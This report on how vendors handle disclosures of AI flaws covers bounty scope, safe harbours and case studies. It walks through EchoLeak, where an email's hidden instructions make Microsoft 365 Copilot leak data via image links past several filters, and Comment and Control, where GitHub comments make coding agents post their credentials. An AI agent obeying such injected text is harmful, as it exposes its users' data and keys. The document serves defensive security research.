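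None of the 15 elements concerns a vendor's own legal duties. Among policies that don't mention AI, 36% contain a clause on legal compliance, but the clause requires researchers to obey the law, and three quarters of these policies don't name a specific law. Some policies that cover AI refer to the EU AI Act. A person who finds exposed customer records therefore can't tell from a typical policy whether anyone with legal training will see the report. Company A dealt with this in its internal triage rules, and other companies may do the same, but a survey of published policies would not show this.

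### Which flaws are in scope

The 48 policies contain 140 statements that a particular kind of AI flaw is in or out of scope. The table gives the counts for eight kinds.

| Kind of flaw | What happens | In scope | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Someone reaches data they have no right to see | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Authorisation | Someone takes actions they have no right to take | 8 of 8 | 100% |
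| Model extraction | Someone copies a model or its secrets, for example by querying it | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that a model learns from | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | Text in the input makes the system follow an attacker's instructions | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | The model produces dangerous, offensive or misleading content | 10 of 22 | 45% |
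| Jailbreaking | A user gets the model to ignore its safety limits | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination | The model states something false as fact | 1 of 7 | 14% |

The paper's text also gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, but its counts produce the rates shown here.

The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection is based on only the 14 policies that took a position on it. The ten that accept it represent less than 4% of the 264 vendors. If two more of the 14 accepted it, the rate would rise to 86%, and if two fewer did, it would fall to 57%. The ranking is more reliable than the individual figures, because the gap between unauthorised data access and hallucination is too large for a few policies to close.

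The wording of a report probably matters too. Vendors accepted 29 of the 32 kinds of flaw that their policies defined by a security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another, but only 25 of the 50 that concerned what the product generates. The developer who tested VibeCoder could have titled the report "Prompt injection through a web page" or "Project data sent to an outside address". Both titles are accurate, but the second describes a result that almost every vendor with a position on it accepts.

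Rewording doesn't help with biased or false answers. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the public AI Incident Database that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such problems. The real mismatch may be smaller because the database relies heavily on press reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a security flaw that a vendor quietly fixed.

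### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues call 46 vendors (17%) proactive because they say in their policies how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they want, often with examples or testing guides. The travel search company Skyscanner supplies sample queries for testing its AI for bias. Another 29, among them Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub at the time, sent AI issues to an unpaid side channel such as a web form or a separate email address.

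The largest group is the 115 vendors (44%) whose policies don't mention AI. These vendors may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, is one of them, and it has patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Another 49 vendors whose policies don't mention AI use a bounty platform, and platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now offer AI categories for incoming reports. A finder can select "prompt injection" there without knowing whether the vendor will accept the report.

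Piao and colleagues label the last 103 vendors (39%) restrictive, which is a poor name for most of them. Ninety-six simply have no channel, and a start-up that never got round to writing a policy might be glad of an email. Only seven vendors, less than 3% of the sample, considered AI reports and refused them. One of those, the bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary. (These seven and the 46 proactive vendors add up to 53, slightly more than the 48 in the paper's main count of policies that mention AI.)

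The study's data end in August 2025, and vendors revise these rules often. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes since 2018, most of them from 2023 onwards. OpenAI has since opened a paid programme for the reports it used to send to its side channel.

### What a published policy leaves out

A count of vendors' policies doesn't show whether anyone reads the reports, how triage staff apply the rules or how many reports lead to a fix. It also misses private bounties and internal testing, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper cites a 2022 case in which Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson told several companies that invisible characters in a text could mislead their commercial language models. Boucher and Anderson received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. To compare how vendors handle reports, researchers would need to know how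 many each vendor receives, what share it accepts and how long it takes to fix the flaws.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted agents instead of companies in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They recorded what developers had made public by the end of 2025 about 30 widely used general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Eighteen of the 30 (60%) had a bug bounty or a disclosure programme. This is close to the 64% of vendors with a channel in the Edinburgh study, even though the Index's selection was weighted towards large and popular products.

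The Index also records third-party testing, and Staufer and colleagues found it documented for only three agents: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Developers may well have commissioned other tests and kept them private. The researchers used public information and gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. For many of these agents, an outside report is therefore the most likely way for an independent finding to become public. However, a disclosure programme can't fully replace commissioned tests, because outsiders choose what to examine and may never examine a particular agent.

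### Why vendors refuse some reports

Piao and colleagues also collected vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws. The most common, given by eight vendors, is that the reporter has shown no real impact. Seven say the system is behaving as expected, five say nobody can reproduce the behaviour consistently, four say the risk is low, and two say they can't patch the flaw.

The argument about impact is strongest for jailbreaks. Google explains in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. If someone coaxes a chatbot into insulting them, it is hard to name a victim. A prompt injection, by contrast, harms the agent's user through something a stranger wrote. Piao and colleagues describe the view that vendors should judge a flaw by its result. On this view, if customer data leaks, the vendor should pay for the report whether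 the attacker used a prompt injection or an SQL injection, a much older attack that inserts commands into a database query.

Vendors who call a flaw expected behaviour are partly disputing what the product is for. Piao and colleagues compare AI products to spell-checkers, which nobody expects to block corrections to an abusive letter. On this view, AI has changed how much harm people expect a vendor to prevent. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers are more critical, observing that some vendors seem to be selling products they admit they can never directly fix.

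They support that criticism with the phrase in their title, which comes from Google, and treat it as a reason for ruling out reports on content safety. But in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google uses the phrase to contrast security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, with abuse risks, which "are often inherent to product features" and need protections against exploitation at scale. Under the rules, Google accepts reports of any abuse risk in the services they cover. Google was explaining why such reports needed their own programme, so the phrase is weak evidence that the company had given up on the problem.

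Meta excludes some behaviour because it "cannot consistently be reproduced". This is the wrong standard for an agent, since even an injection that rarely works can be useful to an attacker. A vendor could instead ask for the number of attempts and successes, as Company A does on its form. Some of the nine most active vendors already accept otherwise excluded reports when the reporter demonstrates harm or supplies strong proof.

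OpenAI argued that model safety issues don't suit a bounty because they are not separate vulnerabilities that "can be fixed directly". Google adds that it pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't justify refusing the reports. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track safety reports through a dedicated channel and watch the trends. A hundred jailbreaks on the same subject would show a vendor where its safeguards are weak, even if it never fixes any of them individually.

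### Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

Nearly all the agents in the Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The kinds of reports these companies accept therefore affect many businesses that build on their models, including some with no disclosure process of their own.

Google opened a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, after paying more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. According to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), the program puts security flaws and abuse risks under one set of rules. Concerns about content go through the feedback button inside the product, because it records the user's context and the model version, which the safety teams need for diagnosis. This is a sensible way to avoid missing version numbers, but it suits a user who has just seen a bad answer better than a researcher who wants to submit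 the results of 200 tests.

Google's AI bug bounty programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended), according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes eight categories of flaw that Google does reward, including attacks that change a victim's account or data, so a prompt injection that has this effect can still qualify.

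In October 2026, Google stopped accepting product reports for its open-source bounty until 2027 because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Flaws closely linked to Google's AI products still go to its AI or Cloud programme.

OpenAI runs two public bounties. Its security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 26 March 2026, takes reports of serious abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Its scope includes agents that an attacker's text can hijack, misuse of the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting agents to tools), leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and weaknesses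 in account and platform integrity.

OpenAI lets the teams behind its two bounties pass reports to each other, so a report sent to the wrong programme isn't automatically rejected. This removes one of the problems with the narrow definition of a vulnerability. OpenAI's rules have also changed a lot since 2024, when they excluded issues in the AI itself.

The safety bounty still has demanding conditions. OpenAI accepts an injection only if it works at least half the time, so the VibeCoder leak, which succeeded in three of 20 runs, would not have qualified. Jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information are out of scope. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes a clause under which other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The requirement for remediation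 steps retains the old objection to unfixable flaws, because the finder now has to show that a fix exists, which is hard for an outsider who can't see the model's training or hidden instructions.

For a few severe harms, OpenAI invites selected people to look for jailbreaks. Under its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), researchers with relevant experience could apply to search for a single prompt that would defeat ChatGPT Agent's safeguards on ten biological and chemical safety questions. This kind of contest avoids the trouble with duplicates because OpenAI decides in advance what counts as success.

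OpenAI's policy on CVE identifiers covers only technical security vulnerabilities, and the company sends jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses to other channels. Deployers that rely on CVE records to learn about problems in their suppliers' products may therefore miss these safety reports, even ones that earned a reward.

Microsoft stands out for how it rates severity. Piao and colleagues found that it had made more AI-specific changes to its policy than any other vendor, mostly to its reward criteria. It publishes a separate table that classifies the severity of common AI flaws, including manipulation of a model's output, tampering with the model or its training data, and extraction of private information through its answers. A finder can use the table to estimate a rating before submitting a report and to challenge the triage team's rating if it seems too low. Microsoft describes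 adversarial perturbation as input that leads to a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". This definition is awkward for agents because a flaw that appears only in some runs is not deterministic and would have to qualify under another heading.

Anthropic has gone furthest in inviting jailbreaks. It states in its policy that it actively seeks reports on model safety concerns in Claude, and it expanded its bounty to cover ways around its safeguards. Piao and colleagues link this to the view that such defences improve with attention, even if nobody can make the underlying model completely secure. In May 2025 Anthropic offered rewards for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions. Finding flaws at that stage let Anthropic change the safeguards before customers depended on them.

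| Programme | Highest reward | Date of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI products | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | October 2025 | SecurityWeek, TechRadar |
| Microsoft, AI flaws in its Dynamics 365 and Power Platform business software | $30,000 | April 2025 | Microsoft's announcement |
| OpenAI, security | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | November 2026 | Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* |
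| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | March 2026 | *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | May 2025 | Anthropic's announcement |

The maximum rewards are a poor guide to typical payments. OpenAI reserves its $100,000 maximum for exceptional findings and pays at most $30,000, before bonuses, for an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or its API. That is still four times the maximum for a safety report, so a finder whose discovery could go to either programme has a clear incentive to present it as a security flaw. OpenAI's two teams then have to decide which programme it belongs in.

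OpenAI raised its security rewards when its engineers were already using its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. Pogorelec describes the bounty as a complement to that internal work. The company is evidently willing to pay well for flaws its own searches miss.

### What a safe harbour can promise

A person who tests an AI system without permission may break anti-hacking law, the vendor's terms of service or both. A safe harbour reduces that risk. In a well-drafted one, the vendor authorises research that follows its rules, waives its own legal claims over that research, and sets aside any terms of service that would otherwise forbid it.

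Of all 264 vendors, including those with no policy, only about a fifth offer a safe-harbour clause. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others. The difference probably reflects how thorough the policies are in general, since those that mention AI are also more likely to state response times and excluded flaws.

The promise usually has conditions. A July 2024 version of OpenAI's bounty rules denies safe harbour to anyone who uses threats or extortion to get a response. Researchers must use their own accounts, stay within scope, and keep details confidential until OpenAI authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. Company A's policy lets the finder publish after 90 days by default, whereas OpenAI's permission might come later than that.

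OpenAI's rules also tell a researcher who comes across other people's data to stop, report at once and delete every copy. Deleting the copies protects those people from a second leak, but it can destroy evidence of whose data the flaw exposed. Company A's lawyer asked the finder to keep the records sealed for a few days to preserve that evidence. Researchers should ask the company before deleting anything, and companies should word their rules to allow this.

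A company can waive only its own legal claims. Suppose a researcher tests an agent that runs on a cloud provider's servers, uses another developer's model and exposes a customer's records. The cloud provider, the model developer and the customer may each have claims that the agent's vendor can't waive. The vendor also can't bind a prosecutor, because the state brings criminal charges and doesn't need the victim's agreement. But the vendor's permission still matters in a criminal case. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely concerns access without authorisation, and it is hard to convict someone of that when the system's owner had publicly invited the access.

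In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act where the evidence shows good-faith security research, which gives researchers some protection that doesn't depend on the vendor. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make the products or their users safer. The Department said that someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owners doesn't qualify by calling it research. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors, foreign authorities and companies with civil claims can still act. A defendant also can't enforce the policy in court.

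Its definition also refers to security flaws, and a researcher who tests whether a hiring agent ranks women lower, or whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, may not be looking for one. Such work can also break a vendor's usage rules even without unauthorised access, and the vendor may close the researcher's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and other researchers therefore asked AI companies to commit not to sue over good-faith safety research and not to suspend the accounts of people who carry it out.

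In January 2026, HackerOne, which hosts bounties for many companies, published terms for this kind of work called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, exempt it from conflicting terms of service and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The terms cover only AI systems the adopting company owns or controls. If Company A adopted them, a researcher could test the apps its staff had built, but would still need a similar promise from Vendor V before probing VibeCoder itself.

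## EchoLeak: an outside report on Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending one of its employees an email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Copilot can read whatever the employee using it can read. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft published it in June as CVE-2025-32711.

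Microsoft had a security response team, a bug bounty and a published severity table for AI flaws, so it was better prepared for such a report than most vendors in the Edinburgh study. The lack of a reporting channel or policy therefore can't explain why Microsoft's own testers missed EchoLeak.

### From report to publication

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim finds the flaw after about three months of studying Copilot, and reports it to Microsoft |
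| April | Microsoft reserves a CVE identifier and tries a first fix |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems around the flaw, then completes a fix on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes the CVE record and Aim publishes its research |

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, interviewed Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, who considered five months very long for a fix. Gruss said that because the flaw was new, it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it. The customary 90 days would have run out by the start of May at the latest, about when Microsoft was learning that its first fix was incomplete. Aim chose to wait, which was probably right for Copilot's customers, who had no setting that would have protected them, but it meant that companies with similar assistants got their warning five months late.

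Microsoft evidently didn't play down the flaw. It scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The copy of the CVE record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the components of both scores. Both scorers gave the attack 3.9 points for ease of exploitation. The US database counted only the loss of confidential data, worth 3.6 points, for a total of 7.5. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity and judged that the damage reached beyond the component containing the flaw, which raised the impact to 4.7. CVSS multiplies the total by 1.08 when damage spreads in this way, so Microsoft's score was (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3.

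Customers did not have to install or change anything. Microsoft's advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. A spokesperson told Goldman that Microsoft had dealt with the flaw before any customers were affected. CISA also recorded no exploitation, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack.

### How an unread email could release data

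When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The search can pick up emails from strangers, since they are in the mailbox too.

An employee might ask about the company's leave policy. The search returns an internal document and the stranger's email, which the attacker has made look relevant to many common questions. The model follows instructions in the email and adds an image to its answer, putting confidential text from the other passages in the image's web address. Browsers load images automatically, so the request goes out with the data in it. Researchers call this a zero-click attack, although the employee has to use Copilot at some point.

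Microsoft had anticipated most of this. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account of the protections they encountered. The third column below is an inference from how the protections fit together, and Microsoft may have reasoned differently.

| Protection | Purpose | Why a gap in it might have seemed tolerable | How it failed |
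|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for incoming text | Keep injected instructions away from the model | Data had no obvious way out | The email read like a note to a person |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | An employee would still have to click, and the browser would block outside images | It missed some ways of writing a link |
| List of approved sites | Stop the browser loading images from elsewhere | The sites belonged almost entirely to Microsoft's own services | An approved service would fetch outside addresses on request |
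| Source references | Show which documents an answer used | They were there to inform users, and other protections had to stop attacks | Copilot could leave the email out |

A tester who found only the gap in the link filter could reasonably have rated it minor. Aim's first version of the attack needed a click from the employee, a later version needed the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site, and the last needed only ordinary use of Copilot. The gap in the filter hadn't changed, but it became much more serious once the researchers combined it with the other gaps.

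Combining several protections can also give a false sense of safety. If three protections each let through 1% of attacks, and they fail independently, only one attack in a million gets past all three. Those odds apply only if the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. An attacker who can see how far each attempt got can work on one protection at a time, keeping what worked, and get past all three in about 300 attempts, an average of 100 for each.

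### Why internal testing misses flaws

Testers can miss a flaw simply because it is rare. Suppose an agent goes wrong once in 100,000 sessions and its developer runs 20,000 independent test sessions. By the formula used for VibeCoder, the chance that all of them look fine is

(1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ e^−0.2 ≈ 82%.

The developer would need to run about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw. Once the agent is in use, the flaw would appear about ten times in a million sessions, and the chance of it never appearing would be less than one in 20,000. Because there are so many customers, they run into rare flaws that a careful developer has missed.

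Repeating tests can help reveal rare flaws, but not a flaw that depends on a combination nobody has tried. Suppose testers have 50 kinds of incoming text, 20 ways for the assistant to format an answer and 30 approved destinations for web requests. They can test each item separately with 100 tests, but there are 50 × 20 × 30 = 30,000 combinations. If one of these leaks data and they haven't tried it, repeating their existing tests won't reveal the leak. Software could test all 30,000, but it would still miss a leak that depends on an item nobody listed. Testers who assume that approved services are harmless may leave them out.

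EchoLeak depended on a combination of conditions, including an email that nobody would write by accident, so employees could have used Copilot normally for many sessions without encountering the flaw. It also depended partly on chance, because Copilot's search had to retrieve the email. Ravia reports that the search did so for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

The combination resembled flaws Microsoft already knew about. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the employee then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim's report. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim can therefore fairly claim the first such attack that needs no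 click, but not the first use of email to steal data from an AI assistant.

Microsoft's testers had most of what they needed to find the flaw, but Aim had three months to spend on one question. After the report arrived, Microsoft found further problems around the flaw, which suggests that its staff mainly hadn't known where to look. Microsoft's advisory also credits one of its own employees alongside Aim's team. That employee may have found part of the flaw independently, or may just have helped after the report came in.

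Even if users encounter a flaw, the company may not hear about it. In the rare-flaw example, ten sessions in a million go wrong. If one affected user in 20 notices, and one in five of those knows where to write, the company can expect 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1 reports per million sessions, or one per ten million. Publicising the reporting channel increases only the share of users who know where to write.

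Hardly anyone would have noticed an EchoLeak attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, explains that the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image or link, in an answer that didn't mention the email. The report had to come from someone who was deliberately looking for such a flaw and knew that Microsoft's security team would accept the report.

### What outsiders could not find out

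Aim's researchers didn't know how Copilot's search engine compares texts, so they couldn't calculate which wording it would favour and instead made the email cover many subjects. Ravia tells customers that they were very likely at risk until the fix, and that none were affected. The second statement depends entirely on Microsoft, because the researchers couldn't search its logs to see whether anyone had used the technique before them.

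Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had little information to help them tell whether they had lost data. In the CVE record, Microsoft entered a dash for the affected version and gave no date for when the flaw first appeared. Customers also cannot test Copilot as it was in early 2025.

A customer's own network logs probably wouldn't show whether the flaw had been exploited either, because in the final version of the attack the employee's browser contacted an approved Microsoft service that staff at a company using Office would use all day. A record of the emails Copilot retrieved for each answer and the web addresses it included would be better evidence. Customers who hadn't kept such a record would have to ask Microsoft for one. They could also ask how far back Microsoft's search for exploitation went and what it looked for, because the advisory doesn't cover either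 point.

Until 2024, Microsoft issued CVEs for cloud flaws when it needed customers to take action, as it explained in *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022). It now issues them even when customers don't need to do anything, as it noted in *Toward greater transparency* (2024). Under the earlier practice, EchoLeak would probably have had no CVE, and customers would have had to learn about it from Aim or the press.

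### Turning the report into a permanent test

Reddy and Gujral advise companies to turn the failures they find into regression tests, which a company repeats after each change. Company A runs such tests after each new build of VibeCoder.

To test for EchoLeak, Microsoft could create a fictional employee, put a made-up secret in one of the employee's files and the attack email in the inbox, and ask Copilot ordinary questions. Copilot fails the test if the secret reaches a server outside the company. Checking for this is better than judging the wording of Copilot's answers, because the answers in EchoLeak looked harmless. The number of test runs can be calculated the same way as for VibeCoder.

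Each protection also needs its own test, with the others switched off. The attack worked only because the classifier, the link filter and the list of approved sites all failed, so Microsoft could pass a test of the whole attack by repairing any one of them, leaving the other gaps for the next attacker to use. To test the link filter, testers would try every way of writing a link that they can think of and check that none gets through.

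They can also replace the fixed parts of the attack with lists and have software try the combinations. In the earlier example, adding one newly reported destination to the list creates 50 × 20 = 1,000 new tests, most of which the finder won't have tried. A company can therefore use one report to look for related flaws as well as the original.

Reddy and Gujral suggest using failures as training data too. A company that does this should keep some attacks out of the training set, because a classifier may learn to recognise the test emails without getting better at spotting new ones.

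### Later flaws in Copilot

Researchers later found several close relatives of EchoLeak, which suggests that Microsoft didn't fix the whole class of flaw in 2025. In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed another command injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could reveal information without any action by the user. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), it also scored 9.3, and nobody was known to have exploited it.

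In June 2026, the security company Varonis published SearchLeak, an attack that combined three bugs to steal emails and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft gave it a severity score of 6.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The bugs included prompt injection and a timing fault in how the page was displayed, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026). In August, Varonis published CoSnitch, another chain of flaws. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes how malicious links and false entries in Copilot's memory could make it leak data.

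The most similar report came from the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that Copilot retrieved when an employee asked it something. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no case in which they had been used in a real attack.

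Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial reason to think so. A run of reports can also mean that more people are looking for flaws, and Copilot had gained features since 2025 that may have created new ways for data to leak. But it is hard to explain in those terms why at least one of the new attacks sent data out through an image address, as EchoLeak had. Microsoft's 2025 fix seems to have closed the route that Aim reported, and perhaps some similar ones, but not every route of that kind.

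This class of flaw is hard to eliminate because it comes from what makes the assistant useful. According to Willison, data theft becomes possible whenever a system can access private data, reads an attacker's text and can send data out. Gruss similarly blames the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one "thought process". Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside material only when the employee asks for it. They ran no experiments, so it is uncertain how well this would work, but it would stop Copilot from reading a stranger's email to answer a question about leave policy. It would also make Copilot worse at everyday questions, such as whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery date, unless the employee remembered to ask it to read outside mail.

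## One flaw in several vendors' coding agents

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE identifier and a public advisory, although customers had nothing to install. Anthropic, Google and GitHub (which Microsoft owns) paid for a report of a similar flaw in their coding agents, but none of them assigned a CVE or published an advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

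Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found the flaw in Anthropic's agent and then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to test the others. Guan named the attack Comment and Control, after "command and control", the channel attackers use to direct machines they have taken over.

### How a comment could release a project's keys

Software teams keep their code in repositories on GitHub. Outsiders can propose a change to the code in a public repository (a pull request) or report a problem (an issue). GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can start a program whenever someone does either. Many teams use it to start an AI agent that reviews the change or sorts the issue.

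The agent holds credentials, such as the API key for its model and a token that lets it post in the repository. In Comment and Control, an outsider puts instructions in a title or comment. The agent follows them and posts the credentials where the outsider can read them. The whole attack takes place on GitHub, so the attacker doesn't need a server.

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the Johns Hopkins team's paper with Guan, attributes the danger to much the same combination as in EchoLeak: text from an outsider, access to secrets and a way to disclose them. A review agent has to read outsiders' text to do its job, so a team has to limit the agent's credentials or tools.

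Using one of these agents didn't automatically expose a repository. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests from an outsider's copy of the code, but some teams override this. Fendley and colleagues searched 112,568 GitHub workflows (the files that tell GitHub Actions what to run) and found 4,174 that they could hijack. These relied on 15 widely used add-ons, including official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen and Cursor. The researchers tested copies in private repositories with made-up credentials, so no project lost real ones.

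In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked only at workflows that use AI agents. They confirmed 496 exploitable cases in 13,392 workflows, about one per 27. The two teams sampled different projects and defined an attack differently, so their totals don't conflict. Either total is far more than a finder could report by writing to each project. Contacting the owners of 4,174 workflows would take about 350 hours at five minutes a message.

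### What the three vendors did

Guan published the findings on 15 April 2026. The table combines Guan's post, copied in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), with The Next Web's report and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
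| What the victim had to do | Nothing | Nothing | Assign the attacker's issue to Copilot |
| Response to the report | Accepted it in 2025 and rated it critical, first 9.3 and then 9.4 | Accepted it | Closed it as a known issue, then reopened it |
| Payment | $100, November 2025 | $1,337 | $500, March 2026 |
| Change to the product | Blocked one command and expanded the security notes in the documentation | Added warnings to the agent's instructions | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
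| What remained | Other tools the review didn't need | The same tools as before | The design that exposed the credentials |
| CVE or advisory | None | None | None |

Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the technique could also steal GitHub tokens. It could, and Anthropic raised the severity score. The $100 payment seems too low for a flaw scored at 9.4, given that Anthropic had offered $25,000 that year for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That may explain the low payment, but the limitation is a problem for a product that checks strangers' code for security flaws.

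GitHub first said the Copilot flaw was a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code, which contained a filter meant to keep credentials away from the commands the agent runs. Because GitHub had built this protection, it could hardly call the leak acceptable. It reopened the report but still described the problem as a known architectural limitation and the $500 as a thank-you.

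A vendor may fail to reproduce such a flaw because it uses the wrong test. Fendley and colleagues tried two existing automated attack methods on nine combinations of agent add-on and model, with up to ten rounds per trial. Neither method got past the restrictions in the six combinations that had them. Their own tool, which accounts for how each workflow is set up, succeeded in all nine. A triage team that relied on the older methods would have closed six valid reports.

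The fixes were also partial. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool should still work in principle with different wording, but had not attempted a full bypass after the change. Fendley and colleagues write that Google fixed the flaw, whereas Guan says that Google added warnings but did not change the agent's capabilities. Guan's description is more useful to deployers, because the version of Google's workflow that Fendley and colleagues attacked already labelled the outsider's text as untrusted in its instructions, and the attack still worked.

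Guan recommends giving an agent only the tools and credentials its job requires, because a list of forbidden commands will always miss some. This resembles Vendor V's second fix for VibeCoder, which used ordinary software to control where data could go. A team can apply Guan's advice without waiting for the vendor if someone has told it about the problem.

### What a fix without an advisory leaves undone

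GitHub Actions users choose which version of an add-on to run. Some follow a label that the publisher moves to each new release. Others pin an exact version so that an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can't slip in new code. Pinning is good security practice, but it also keeps out the publisher's fixes until someone changes the version by hand. Vulnerability scanners look for CVE records, so they would not have alerted these users to a fix released without one. As a result, users who pin can stay exposed longer than those who follow the label.

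A team whose credentials have already been stolen needs to replace them as well as update the agent, because updating doesn't disable a stolen key. The team also needs to check old comments and logs for signs of theft. Anthropic's new security notes would help someone setting up the tool for the first time, but a team that installed it a year earlier has little reason to reread the documentation.

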